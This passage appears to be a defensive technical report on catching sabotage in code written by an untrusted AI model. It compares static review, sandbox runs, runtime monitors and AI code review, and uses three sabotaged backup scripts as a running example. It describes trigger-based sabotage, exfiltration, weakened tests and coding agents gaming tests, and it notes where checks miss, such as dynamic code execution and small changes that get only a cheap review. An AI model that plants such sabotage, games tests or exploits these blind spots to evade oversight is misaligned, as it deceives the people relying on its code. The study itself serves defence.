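This chance can never exceed q, however many times the checker runs the code. For version C on a randomly chosen day, q is 12/365 and r is 1, so 300 runs that day have the same 3% chance as one.

The same problem affects any condition about the machine, such as its installed programs or disk size, because every copy is identical. *Does Every Second Count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from running Windows malware in a sandbox. Malware from the Blackmoon family looks for particular programs to attack and stops if none of them is running. None was running in the sandbox, so the malware stopped, and it would have stopped again if the test had been repeated on the same setup.

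The reviewer also can't know p in advance, and an untrusted model could have chosen a condition that random inputs almost never meet, so it is better to choose inputs deliberately. Setting the sandbox's clock to each day of a 31-day month would expose version C with certainty in 31 runs. If a static review has already found the date test, two runs are enough, one on the first of the month and one on any other day.

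The checker can draw more test cases from the other branches the reviewer found and from situations that backup scripts often handle badly, such as an empty database, a full disk or an unreachable server. For conditions that depend on the machine, the checker can at best copy the production settings closely. Changing the clock can itself cause failures, for instance by making a security certificate look expired, so the checker should find out why a run failed before blaming the script.

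### Record files, processes and connections

Almost everything a script does outside its own memory goes through system calls, which makes them a natural place to record. Linux has a facility called eBPF that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, so the checker can log these calls without altering the script. At a minimum, the trace should contain:

- every file the script opens, changes or deletes, including attempts that fail
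- every process it starts, with the full command and the process that started it
- every connection it attempts, with the address and the amount of data
- copies of the files it writes and of everything the stand-in services receive.

The script must not be able to edit this record. Tracekit Box keeps its log on the host, out of the agent's reach, and stops the job if it can't save a required entry. But it logs only what crosses the boundary of the virtual machine, so if a command inside starts ten other programs, the log doesn't list each one. Recording inside the virtual machine adds that detail, but code that took over the virtual machine's kernel could falsify it. If the two records disagree, the checker should trust the one on the host.

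### How long to watch

The backup script ends by itself, so the checker can watch the whole run. Many programs don't end, so someone has to choose when to stop them. Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless test program to commercial analysis services, where 32 sandboxes each ran it for between 30 seconds and four minutes.

The researchers ran 100,000 Windows programs for up to 15 minutes each to find out what such time limits miss. About 86,000 were malicious, and these were run on the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The researchers recorded every basic block (a stretch of code without branches) that ran. Of all the blocks that ran within the 15 minutes, 98% had run within the first two. Even among programs still running at the end, more than 90% of the blocks had run in the first minute. System calls continued at a steady rate, but they mostly came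 from code that had already run, as when malware encrypts one file after another. A classifier for telling malicious programs from harmless ones did no better with ten minutes of system calls than with two.

The 98% is a share of the code that ran during the test, and a single run typically executed only 10% to 40% of a program's code. Waiting longer rarely reveals new behaviour, but the code that never ran could still be harmful. Version C, for example, would look as harmless after 15 minutes as after two.

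The researchers also excluded about a tenth of the programs because those programs did too little in the sandbox to count as having run properly. Some malware pauses before acting, and 3.1% of the malicious programs paused for more than three minutes in total. The sandbox skipped these pauses, an easy precaution that only 4 of the 32 commercial sandboxes included.

Two minutes may be far too short to list every host a program contacts. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Rossow and others that ran malware for up to an hour and saw only 23.6% of the contacted addresses in the first five minutes. They also recommend remeasuring the cut-off regularly, because malware changes. In *DySec*, Mehedi, Islam and colleagues (2025) used the same two-minute limit for Python packages and acknowledged that they could miss delayed harm.

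When the backup script ends, the checker should look for processes the script left running and for new scheduled jobs on the machine. If there are any, the checker should keep recording, and can move the machine's clock forward to the next scheduled time.

### Compare the trace with the task

Before the run, the checker lists the actions the task should cause. The honest backup script should read the database, start the export and encryption tools, write a temporary file, send one encrypted file to the backup server and delete the temporary file. After the run, the checker compares the trace with the list and looks for extra or missing actions. Ordinary tools open dozens of library and settings files, so it helps to run the export tool alone first to see what it normally does.

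Three runs are enough to separate all three sabotaged versions from the honest script.

| Run | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th of the month, other hosts blocked | An attempted connection to an outside host | A failed download | Same as the honest script |
| 15th of the month, stand-ins accept connections | Customer names arrive at the outside host's stand-in | The saved helper runs, and its effects are in the trace | Same as the honest script |
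| 1st of the month, stand-ins accept connections | As on the 15th | As on the 15th, unless the helper has a date test of its own | Customer names are readable in the file on the backup server |

In the last run, the process list gives a hint about version C, since the encryption tool never starts. But a script could start the tool and still send the unencrypted file, so the checker has to open the file that arrived.

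A script could encrypt an empty file, or encrypt the data with a key that nobody has, and still report success. The checker therefore tests the backup by restoring it. They take the file from the stand-in server, decrypt it with the company's key, load it into an empty database and compare the records with the originals. This test also catches version C when the clock is right, because an unencrypted file fails at the decryption step.

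### Discard the copy

After testing the backup script, the checker keeps the trace and the files that the stand-ins received, and deletes the rest. Deleting the whole copy is safer than cleaning it, because cleaning removes only what somebody thought to look for.

A shell agent may have done work in the sandbox that the organisation wants to keep. *Sandlock* holds back file changes until the run ends, lets the user preview them, and then applies or discards them all. Tracekit Box turns the changes into a patch (a list of edits), accepts or rejects each file separately before writing anything to the real project, and requires explicit consent for sensitive files.

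Each run should normally start from a fresh copy, because a file left over from one run can change which branch the next run takes. Mehedi and colleagues gave every package its own environment because the installer would skip any supporting package that was already present, leaving the trace incomplete. But a nightly script can store information from one night to the next, and starting fresh would hide any behavior that depends on it, so one of the tests should simulate several nights in a row on the same copy.

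### Recording package installs with DySec

Mehedi and colleagues tested how well malicious packages can be detected from installation traces, without anyone reading the code. They installed 14,271 packages from PyPI, 7,127 of them malicious, on 16 small computers on an isolated network. Their tool, DySec, recorded each installation with eBPF for 120 seconds and reduced the trace to 36 features, such as the directories the installer opened, the network ports it contacted and the sequences of system calls it made. They trained four kinds of machine-learning model on these features to separate malicious packages from harmless ones.

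The best model classified 96.0% of the test packages correctly. Its error counts give a recall of about 95% and a false positive rate of about 3.2%. Mehedi and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on one type of record at a time, which gives some idea of what is worth recording.

| Record | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|
| Sequences of system calls, grouped by purpose | 94.6% |
| Files and directories opened | 93.6% |
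| Amount of reading and writing | 92.0% |
| Counts of operating-system operations | 88.5% |
| Network connections | 83.7% |
| The installer's own log | 69.5% |

Recording only network connections would work noticeably worse than recording file access, perhaps because legitimate installations also use the network.

Half of the test packages were malicious. If only one in a thousand were, as in the PyPI screening described earlier, the same error rates would mean that about 3% of flagged packages were malicious. The detection model may have learned to recognise broken packages as well as malicious ones. Setup files were missing from 161 malicious packages but from no harmless ones, and the best-scoring sequence of system calls ended in a "file not found" error. A backup script written by a competent AI model would not have these defects.

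In a second test on 1,000 newer packages, DySec flagged 11 that PyPI listed as harmless. Mehedi and colleagues examined them by hand and judged six to be malicious. PyPI removed four of those, and its maintainers disputed the other two. One was PySocks, whose purpose is to relay network connections. DySec detected that behaviour correctly, but a trace can't show whether the user wanted it.

DySec's procedure installs each package without importing it. Importing a Python module runs every statement at the top level of its file, before the program calls any of the module's functions, so a trace of the installation would miss harmful code placed there. The checker should record a first import as a separate step, and nobody should import an untrusted module on a real machine just to see which functions it contains.

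### What a run can prove

If the trace is accurate and contains harm, the checker knows that the code can do that harm and under which conditions. A clean trace supports a much weaker conclusion. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. A rule has to meet three conditions:

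- The program obeys the rule exactly when each of its possible runs passes a test p, and the monitor can apply p to one run without knowing about the others.
- If an unfinished run fails p, every continuation of it fails too. A later step can't repair a violation, because the program might stop before reaching that step.
- If a run fails p, it already fails after some finite number of steps.

Rules of this kind are safety properties, which state that a particular bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "nothing read yet" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

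That rule would stop the honest backup script, which has to read the database and then send something. A more useful rule would allow the script to connect only to the backup server once it has read the database. This rule would stop version A at its extra connection. A rule against executing downloaded files would stop version B. For version C, the monitor would need a rule against sending unencrypted backups and a way to recognise them. Schneider warns that a rule's effectiveness depends on its definitions. Here, "send" has to include every way the program could send data, and some of these may be hard to find. The program must also be unable to interfere with the monitor.

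Some important rules can't be checked by monitoring a single run. Suppose the backup script posts a status number on a public page, and tonight's number is 7. Monitoring this run can't show whether the 7 reveals something about a customer, because that depends on what the number would have been with different data. In a sandbox, the checker can run the script on two databases that differ in one record and see whether the number changes. The result covers only the databases that the checker tried.

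A monitor also can't enforce the rule that a backup must eventually exist, because the script might still make one at any point before it ends. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor can only report a missed deadline, not prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing. A company worried that a script might silently do nothing needs a separate check each morning that a usable backup exists.

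Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared monitoring with two alternatives. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs and doesn't intervene afterwards. Program rewriting changes the program beforehand so that it can't break the rule, for example by inserting a check of the destination before every network command. Static analysis can enforce a rule only if some procedure always gives the right yes-or-no answer in finite time, and Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure for most interesting questions about behaviour. The paper also found that Schneider's conditions were slightly too broad, because they include some rules that no rewriter or monitor can enforce.

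Their classification groups a sandbox trial with static analysis if the trial runs for a limited time and ends in a yes or no, even though the code runs. In both cases, the checker gives a verdict in advance and the approved script then runs unsupervised. A monitor on the production machine would still be running when version C skips encryption on the 1st and when the server starts supplying a different helper to version B. It can stop a forbidden step whenever it occurs, but it can't certify runs it hasn't observed.

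The machine that makes the real backups should therefore enforce the sandbox's rules too, including the list of approved hosts and the ban on executing downloaded files. The monitor is still limited by what it can observe. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that fails because it can't work out the answer from one that never observes the relevant event. A monitor that logs only addresses and file names never observes that version C's backup is unencrypted. If a monitor stops the script on the 1st, the company avoids a leak but has no backup for that night, so someone needs to receive the alert and make a backup with a script they trust.

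## Which kinds of sabotage each check catches

The three sabotaged backup scripts cover only some of the harm an untrusted model could write into code. The table below extends the list to seven kinds of sabotage, and its last column gives the check more likely to produce usable evidence on the first attempt.

| Sabotage | Evidence in the text | Evidence in a trace | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
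| Open data theft | A route from sensitive data to an unapproved host | A connection to that host, and the data itself if a stand-in server accepts it | Read, using taint analysis |
| Destructive commands | A command that deletes or overwrites files, often with the targets set elsewhere | The exact files that disappeared or changed | Run on a copy |
| Code fetched at run time | A download that the script later executes | Whatever the downloaded copy did during that run | Read, and reject any download without a fixed hash |
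| Harm behind a trigger condition | A test, and the harmful branch behind it | Nothing unusual unless the condition holds | Read, then run with the condition set |
| Planted security flaw | A missing or faulty check | Nothing unusual unless an input exploits the flaw | Read, then run inputs aimed at the suspected flaw |
| Weakened tests | Deleted or loosened tests, or answers copied from them | The code passes the new tests but fails the originals | Read the changes to the tests, then run the originals |
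| Quietly degraded results | A plausible but wrong setting, or a skipped step | Normal files, processes and connections, but poor output | Run, and compare the output with known answers |

The evidence for these recommendations is strongest for destructive commands, where Wu and colleagues compared the two checks directly using twin tasks. A model that also saw a command's effects made far fewer mistakes than one that only read the command.

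A planted security flaw is harder to find by running the code because it may have no effect until someone exploits it. For example, if a login page accepts an empty password for one account, tests with ordinary passwords will still pass. *CyberDual* (2026) reports that AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of the exploitable bugs that an AI agent had planted in real software projects. Those reviewers could examine the whole repository, while the models in the paired-function tests described earlier usually saw one function at a time.

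Sabotage that slightly degrades a program's results is hard to catch by either reading or running the code. Suppose a company asks for a program that learns to spot fraudulent payments, and the untrusted model sets one parameter slightly too low. The code looks reasonable and the program trains and saves its files as expected, but it misses more fraud than it should. To notice this, the checker needs to test the program on payments already known to be fraudulent or legitimate, or compare it with a second program written by someone they trust. Even then, a small loss of accuracy could pass for normal variation.

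### Capability and intent in npm packages

The largest source of data on the first few rows of the table is research on malicious packages. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools in 16 variants on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 harmless packages from npm. The harmless packages were among the most downloaded, chosen partly because popular packages trigger more false alarms. The table gives results for seven of the variants, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

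| Tool | What it looks for | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj static | Any use of a sensitive function | 50.4% | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| OSSGadget | Suspicious text patterns | 50.4% | 91.6% | 79.3% |
| Packj trace | Sensitive operations during a sandbox run | 56.8% | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| GuardDog | Data flows and known bad patterns | 97.0% | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| GENIE | Data flows that meet strict conditions | 99.8% | 46.1% | 0.1% |
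| SocketAI | A language model's opinion of the code | 98.2% | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard | A language model's opinion, with examples of known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues explain most of these differences by distinguishing what a piece of code can do (capability) from the purpose it serves (intent). For example, JavaScript programs use the function `child_process.exec` to start other programs. A build script needs it to compile code, and a backdoor can use it to run an attacker's commands. The call is the same in both, so a tool that checks only the call can't distinguish them.

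Packj static checks only for capability, flagging any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. Nearly all malware uses at least one, but so do most popular packages, so the tool catches almost all malware but also flags 85.5% of the harmless packages. OSSGadget has a cruder version of the same problem, since many of its false alarms come from the names of download tools in documentation and comments, which never run.

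GENIE requires much stronger evidence of intent. One of its rules applies only if at least three kinds of system information flow into the same web request. This almost never happens in harmless packages, but code that steals only one or two kinds doesn't trigger the rule. GuardDog requires less evidence. It looks for a route from a sensitive source to the network and ignores a list of legitimate installation commands.

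The two language-model tools, SocketAI and IntelGuard, both use GPT-4.1 mini, so they are especially useful to compare. SocketAI has the model write a report on the code, challenge its own claims that the code is malicious, and then give a final verdict. Guo and colleagues found that the second step led the model to withdraw correct claims. IntelGuard instead searches a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks and gives the model similar examples. It also has the model check whether the code's behaviour matches the package's stated purpose. IntelGuard's recall was 49 percentage points higher than SocketAI's.

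Retrieved examples may not account for the whole gap. SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, so it misses harmful code in any others. Guo and colleagues also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, and the original might do better. But the comparison shows that two reviewers built on the same model can perform very differently, so an organisation should test its whole review procedure instead of relying on the model's reputation.

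An organisation checking an untrusted model's work has an advantage over these scanners because it wrote the request. A scanner has to infer a package's purpose from a description the attacker may have written.

### Averages can hide a blind spot

GuardDog's recall of 89.9% depends heavily on what the malicious packages did. It caught more than 94% of packages that stole data or ran system commands, but only 7% of those that assembled code while running and then executed it, which Guo and colleagues call dynamic code execution. GuardDog's rules weren't designed to detect this. Only 149 of the 6,420 malicious packages did it, so these misses barely lowered overall recall. If an untrusted model hid all its sabotage this way, GuardDog's recall would be closer to 7% than to 90%.

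IntelGuard had a smaller gap, catching 98.5% of packages that stole data and 62.5% of those that inserted harmful content into web pages. GuardDog caught 27% of the packages that inserted harmful web content. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower detection rates for these packages to the tools examining code that runs on a server, whereas the harm happens in the visitor's browser.

Tools also did better when a package contained more of an attack. Average detection across all the tools was 40.0% for collecting information about the machine, 72.2% for sending data out, and 85.4% for packages that did both. One tool's detection rate rose from 3.2% to 79.3%. Legitimate software often reads a computer's name or makes a web request, but putting the name into a request to an unknown host is much more suspicious. A checker who judges commands one at a time can't use this context, which is a good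 reason to review the whole script.

The benchmark also includes malicious packages that resemble version B, with a single system command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Tools that look for JavaScript's own network functions miss this, because the download happens in a separate program. Guo and colleagues conclude that recording which processes start is the only reliable way to detect this pattern. A reader would see the command in the backup script's text, but a trace would also catch it if another program built the command during the run.

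### Choose a second tool for what it adds

Flagging every package that either of two tools flags can only raise recall, but it also combines their false alarms. A good second tool catches many of the malicious packages that the first one missed and adds few false alarms.

IntelGuard is a good partner for GuardDog. The published percentages imply that it would add about 480 correct flags and 80 false ones. Packj static is a terrible one, even though its recall is higher than IntelGuard's. Guo and colleagues report that it would add 665 correct flags and 6,015 false ones, which would cut precision from 97% to about 50%. (GuardDog missed only 647 malicious packages, so the figure of 665 must be slightly too high.)

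Two good tools can miss the same packages. GuardDog missed 10.1% of the malicious packages and IntelGuard missed 6.2%. If their misses were unrelated, only about 0.6% would get past both, but 2.6% did, about four times as many. The overlap is greater for tools that use the same evidence. Two versions of a tool called SAP used different learning methods on the same 140 measurements. They missed almost the same packages, and combining them did not help.

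Another option is to treat a package as malicious only when both tools flag it. This reduces false alarms but misses every malicious package that only one tool catches. Requiring Packj trace to confirm IntelGuard's flags would remove about 33 of IntelGuard's 108 false alarms, but also about 230 of its correct flags. That may be acceptable for ordinary malware scanning if false alarms are very expensive. For sabotage, it would be a mistake to dismiss a reviewer's specific, credible suspicion because one sandbox run showed nothing suspicious, especially if the suspected harm would occur only under certain conditions.

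### Limits of the npm results

Most of this malware was easy to find because the attackers hadn't tried to hide 80.3% of it. Guo and colleagues explain that simple attacks work because npm doesn't scan packages before publication. An untrusted model that knows someone will review its code has much more reason to hide harmful code.

Detection was worse for the 81 packages that checked their surroundings before acting, which is a type of trigger condition. The paper gives their average detection rate as 51.7% in one place and 39.5% in another. Both figures are low, but the sample is small and many of the tools in the average performed poorly in general.

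Guo and colleagues' labelling method probably favoured two of the tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget. Three experts checked whether each package was malicious, and at least two had to agree. To save time, they looked at the places those two tools had flagged instead of reading every package in full. They removed 1,367 packages from the malicious set. If any of these contained malicious code that both tools had missed, the experts could have removed real malware, inflating the two tools' measured recall. Only 68 of the remaining malicious packages escaped both tools.

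The benchmark also doesn't show whether running code inherently produces more false alarms than reading it. Packj trace flagged 63.9% of the harmless packages because its rules treat many normal operations as suspicious, and Packj's static mode flagged even more. DySec, the tool described earlier that records package installations, wrongly flagged only about 3.2% of the harmless packages in a different set. Better rules for judging traces can therefore greatly reduce false alarms. Even the comparison between Packj's two modes is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues describe the static mode as matching function names in one place and monitoring system calls in another.

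### Reading and running Windows malware

A study of Windows malware gives a fairer comparison, because the same kind of model learned from both types of evidence. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) collected 67,000 malicious programs, 100 from each of 670 families (groups of closely related malware), and 16,611 harmless programs. They trained one model on the contents of the files, such as short sequences of bytes. They trained another on what the programs did when run in a sandbox for up to five minutes, and a third on both.

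| Evidence | F1 | Families perfectly separated from harmless programs | Recall on malware, averaged over 13 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 36% | 96.7% |
| Dynamic | 0.926 | 69% | 92.0% |
| Combined | 0.948 | 67% | 99.1% |

The dynamic model had the lowest F1 score, but its errors were concentrated in fewer families, so it made no mistakes on almost twice as many families as the static model. If the recall figures also hold when averaged over families, the dynamic model missed about a quarter of the malware in the families where it made mistakes, while the static model missed only about 5% but made mistakes in twice as many families. A saboteur needs only one method that works, so the worst results matter more than the average score.

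The static model caught more spyware than the dynamic model (97.2% versus 82.9%) but fewer viruses (88.5% versus 93.9%). Viruses typically attach themselves to harmless files, so two files infected with the same virus can have very different contents. Most of the code in a sabotaged backup script is also legitimate, so a tool that classifies the file by its overall appearance could easily miss the harmful part.

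#### Does combining the two help?

Adding sandbox evidence to the static model slightly lowered its F1 score, even though the share of missed malware fell from 3.3% to 0.9% (last column). Dambra and colleagues explain that the recall table covers only malware, whereas the F1 scores also reflect mistakes on harmless programs. This would mean that the combined model caught more malware but also raised more false alarms.

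This explanation doesn't fit all the numbers. More false alarms should lower precision, but the combined model's precision was 0.963, slightly higher than the static model's 0.956. We can therefore be fairly confident that the combined model caught more malware in this test, but not about how it affected the number of false alarms. An organisation looking for rare but serious sabotage might still prefer the combined model, provided it can investigate the extra flags.

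#### When the program does very little

One possible reason for the dynamic model's weaker results is that many programs did little in the sandbox. In more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the programs lacked some of the expected records of files, processes, services or system settings. A program might have been waiting for a command from a server that no longer existed, or might have needed a file the sandbox didn't have.

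Incomplete traces made it harder to identify a program's malware family. The correlation between the share of incomplete traces and identification accuracy was −0.43. For the simpler task of detecting whether a program was malicious, the correlation was only −0.1 and not statistically significant. An incomplete trace was often enough to recognise malware, so incomplete traces don't fully explain why the dynamic model caught less of it.

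However, the researchers had already discarded programs that showed no activity. A company can't discard a proposed script just because nothing notable happened when it ran in a sandbox, so the results leave out some of the cases where running code is least useful.

#### New families and new sources

Malware detection models usually do worse on malware unlike anything they were trained on. On malware from 1,500 new families, the static model caught 81.5%, the dynamic model 89.8% and the combined model 90.8%. Dambra and colleagues suggest that new malware often behaves like old malware even if the files look different. But on a separate set of malware with no identified family, the static model did better, at 94.3% compared with 80.5% for the dynamic model.

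*A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations* (Bettaieb, Lucca et al., 2025) also found that static evidence did better on programs from new sources. The best static and dynamic models had F1 scores of 0.997 and 0.995 on programs from familiar sources, but 0.695 and 0.584 on programs from new ones. The models rarely raised false alarms on the new programs, but the static model caught only 53.7% of the malware and the dynamic model 41.4%.

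The number of families may explain part of the disagreement. Bettaieb and colleagues trained on at most 18 families, compared with 670 for Dambra and colleagues. When Dambra and colleagues trained their dynamic model on only 70 families, its accuracy was 83% on the new families and 24% on the malware with no identified family. With so little variety in training, the result depends heavily on the test set. Bettaieb and colleagues also ran each program for only two minutes without simulating a network, and excluded programs that produced no usable sandbox data. Neither study supports a general rule that either reading or running code works better when the code is unfamiliar.

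### A half-second delay exposed the XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. In early 2024, two of its releases contained a backdoor that let attackers bypass the login checks on some servers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*, one of the project's maintainers planted the backdoor after spending years preparing it. The case is one of the closest human parallels to sabotage by an untrusted model because the harmful code came from a contributor who also did useful work.

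Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while investigating slow logins. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes logins that used too much processor time and errors from a memory-checking tool. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund traced the extra time to the compression library, then found the cause in the code.

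Part of the backdoor was only in the release archives that people downloaded, so reading the project's public repository would not have revealed all of it. The rest was in the repository, obfuscated inside files that looked like test data. A reviewer could have found the extra code by comparing the archive with the repository, or could have asked why the project had added test files that no test used. Reviewers missed the backdoor partly because they weren't looking at everything that would execute, so the inventory step has to include generated files and files that look like data.

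A sandbox run could have missed the backdoor too, because it became active only in particular builds and environments. Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started the login server by hand, and he had to recreate the settings of a normal server before the delay appeared. Repeating the manual run with the same settings would not have revealed the delay, because repetition doesn't help when the trigger depends on a condition that all the runs share.

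After the first release caused errors and crashes, the backdoor's author included changes in the second that were meant to work around them. A checker who reports only a symptom to an untrusted model and asks for a fix could likewise get a better-hidden version of the same sabotage. It is safer to find the cause of the symptom before asking for a fix.

This case supports adding processor time and total running time to the trace and comparing them with those of an earlier trusted version. An unexplained delay isn't proof of sabotage, since legitimate updates also make software slower. Freund wasn't doing a planned security check, and a better-written backdoor might not have caused a noticeable delay. We hear about cases like this because someone found them, so we can't infer from one success how often timing would reveal a backdoor.

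### Tests and judges for gamed solutions

There is less evidence about AI-written code, and some of the best concerns models that cheat on tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in folders that also contained the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could solve the problem properly, copy the expected answers into its program, or edit the tests. The study also looked for heuristic solutions, which are shortcuts that pass many of the tests without solving the whole problem.

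They compared three ways of detecting such behaviour:

- **Held-out tests** are tests that the agent never sees. The researchers set aside 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten.
- **A language-model judge** reads the problem and the final program, but not the tests.
- **Edit detection** flags any change to the test files.

Held-out tests flagged some honest programs and missed some heuristic ones. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Ten of these were gamed or heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual input. Three heuristic solutions from Anthropic's Claude Code passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the tests didn't cover enough cases. Some programs with copied answers failed the visible tests, so checking only programs that passed would have missed them.

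The judges did better. The researchers compared several models as judges on 308 programs from two of the agents, and counted 12 of the programs as gamed or otherwise misaligned. On problems with clear, correct tests, GPT-5 caught every misaligned program and raised one false alarm, on an honest program with an adjustable setting. On the few problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it missed two misaligned programs and raised two false alarms. Adding held-out tests to a judge improved detection only slightly.

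Edit detection was mainly useful for flagging changes that needed an explanation. Google's Gemini CLI deleted or changed the test script in six cases, but all six programs were correct. The deletions were probably routine cleanup. A company should still reject any unrequested change to its tests, because the next one might do harm.

Gabor and colleagues had only 12 positive cases, too few to rank the best judges reliably. They hand-reviewed mainly the programs that at least one method had flagged, so they could have missed positive cases that no method flagged. They also expect judges to do worse on large projects than on short contest problems, and cite another study in which that happened.

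These agents were trying to pass tests, and nobody has shown that they were trying to harm the user. The findings are most relevant to weakened tests and, to a lesser extent, quietly degraded results. They suggest that a reviewer should read the program even if it passes every test, and that hidden tests can catch only failures in the cases they cover. They don't show how well a judge would catch a model that deliberately disguised its shortcut as an honest design choice.

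### How well human malware stands in for model sabotage

Human-written malware is a reasonable stand-in for model-written code that openly steals data, because both have to read the data and send it somewhere, and those operations appear in the text or the trace. The same is partly true of code fetched at run time. Whether a person or a model wrote the code, it is hard to infer intent from what the code can do, since an honest backup script uses many of the same functions as a program that steals data.

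Detection rates apply much less well to other code. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules accounted for more than 90% of its detections. One looks for suspicious commands that npm runs during installation, and the other looks for suspicious web addresses. The backup script has no npm installation step, so a company shouldn't expect GuardDog to catch 89.9% of sabotaged versions of it.

Detection rates can also change when attackers change their methods. One version of SAP caught 87.15% of the malware published in 2021 but 39.49% of the malware from 2023, because attackers' code had become simpler and looked more like ordinary software. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards, but it relies on reports of earlier attacks, and there is no comparable collection of reports on sabotage by AI models.

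Human malware provides some useful examples of harm behind a trigger condition, but results from packages that hid nothing are likely to overstate how well a check catches such harm. Destructive commands are also hard to assess from this data, because the closest npm category, unauthorised file changes, includes both writing harmful files and deleting evidence and doesn't isolate the destruction of a user's work.

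Malware written by humans is a poor stand-in for the last three kinds of sabotage in the table. None of the 11 categories of behaviour in the npm benchmark covers planted security flaws, weakened tests or quietly degraded results. Malware authors have little reason to make a fraud detector slightly less accurate, but an untrusted model could do serious damage that way. To measure recall on these kinds of sabotage, an organisation needs examples built from its own tasks, with an unsabotaged version of each to measure false alarms.

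## What each check costs in money, compute and delay

When Guo and colleagues timed five of the tools in their npm benchmark, some kinds of reading were faster than running the code, but others were not. The packages averaged about 47 files and 2,960 lines of code. Reading requires only the text, while running code in a sandbox requires a machine, a copy of the environment and time for the program to finish.

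| Tool | How it checks a package | Seconds per package | Packages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Rules and data flows | 2.55 | 1,412 |
| OSSGadget | 133 text patterns | 7.94 | 453 |
| SAP | Machine learning on measurements of the code | 9.58 | 376 |
| Packj trace | A sandbox run | 17.90 | 201 |
| SocketAI | Several queries to a language model | 146.34 | 24 |

GuardDog took about a seventh as long as Packj's sandbox run. SocketAI took eight times as long as the sandbox run because it queries a language model several times for each package. The PyPI screening described earlier covered about 2,500 packages a day. At these speeds, one copy of GuardDog could check a day's packages in under two hours and one copy of Packj could do it in about twelve, but checking them with SocketAI would take five copies running around the clock.

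Running more copies of the checker clears a backlog faster but doesn't shorten the time it takes to check any one package. That time hardly matters for a repository that scans uploads overnight, but it matters a lot for a shell agent that can't issue its next command until the check finishes.

SocketAI's time also doesn't represent every language-model reader. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to judge warnings from a bug-finding tool at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Depending on the method, the average time per warning ranged from 2.1 to 109.5 seconds, and the average cost from $0.0011 to $0.12. A language model can therefore be faster or slower than a sandbox run.

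### What AI code review costs in practice

Reviewing a whole change to a software project costs more than judging one warning. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the internet company's internal review system completed 131,246 reviews between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The average review cost $1.19, and the median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. One review in a hundred cost more than $4.45, and one in a hundred took longer than 10 minutes 21 seconds. The system reviewed each change 2.7 times on average because engineers kept revising their code, so the cost per change was about $3.25.

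Cloudflare saves money by assigning each change to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Which changes | AI agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | All larger changes, and any change to a security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

About 60% of reviews were in the full tier. If every review had cost as much as the average full one, the bill would have been 41% higher. The real saving is probably smaller, because the extra agents would have less to read in a small change. The tiers depend on the size of a change and the names of its files. Changing fewer than ten lines could turn the honest backup script into version C, and that change would get a 20-cent review unless the file's location suggested it was related to security.

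Anthropic sells a much more expensive service called Code Review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as "built for depth, not speed". In October 2026, Anthropic's documentation still said that a review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average. Customers can choose to have every revision reviewed, which multiplies the cost. At Cloudflare's rate of 2.7 reviews per change, reviews at $20 each would cost $54 per change.

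Anthropic's price per review is 13 to 21 times Cloudflare's, partly because Anthropic's agents examine each change in the context of the whole codebase and a further step tests each suspected problem against how the code behaves. The price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected problems.

Cloudflare uses its most expensive models only to coordinate the other agents and make the final judgement. It gives text-heavy work, such as checking documentation, to a model that runs on its own platform, and counts that model's cost as zero. The system processes about 900,000 tokens per review, but most of them are repeated text that the model provider has cached and charges less for. The system also removes some material before the review, including most generated files. A checker looking for sabotage would have to put back any of those files that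 will run.

Part of the gap exists because Cloudflare reports its own costs, while Anthropic reports what customers pay. Neither company reports testing both systems on the same changes, so readers can't tell from the prices how much better the more expensive review is.

They are even less informative about sabotage. Cloudflare's security agent reported 484 critical problems in the month, but the company doesn't say how many were real or how many others the agent missed. Cloudflare instructs the agent to ignore "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions", and a trigger condition could easily look like one. Anthropic's service looks by default for bugs that would break a product in use, whereas version C of the backup script appears to work normally. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, which suggests that the findings are usually right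 but doesn't show how many problems the service misses.

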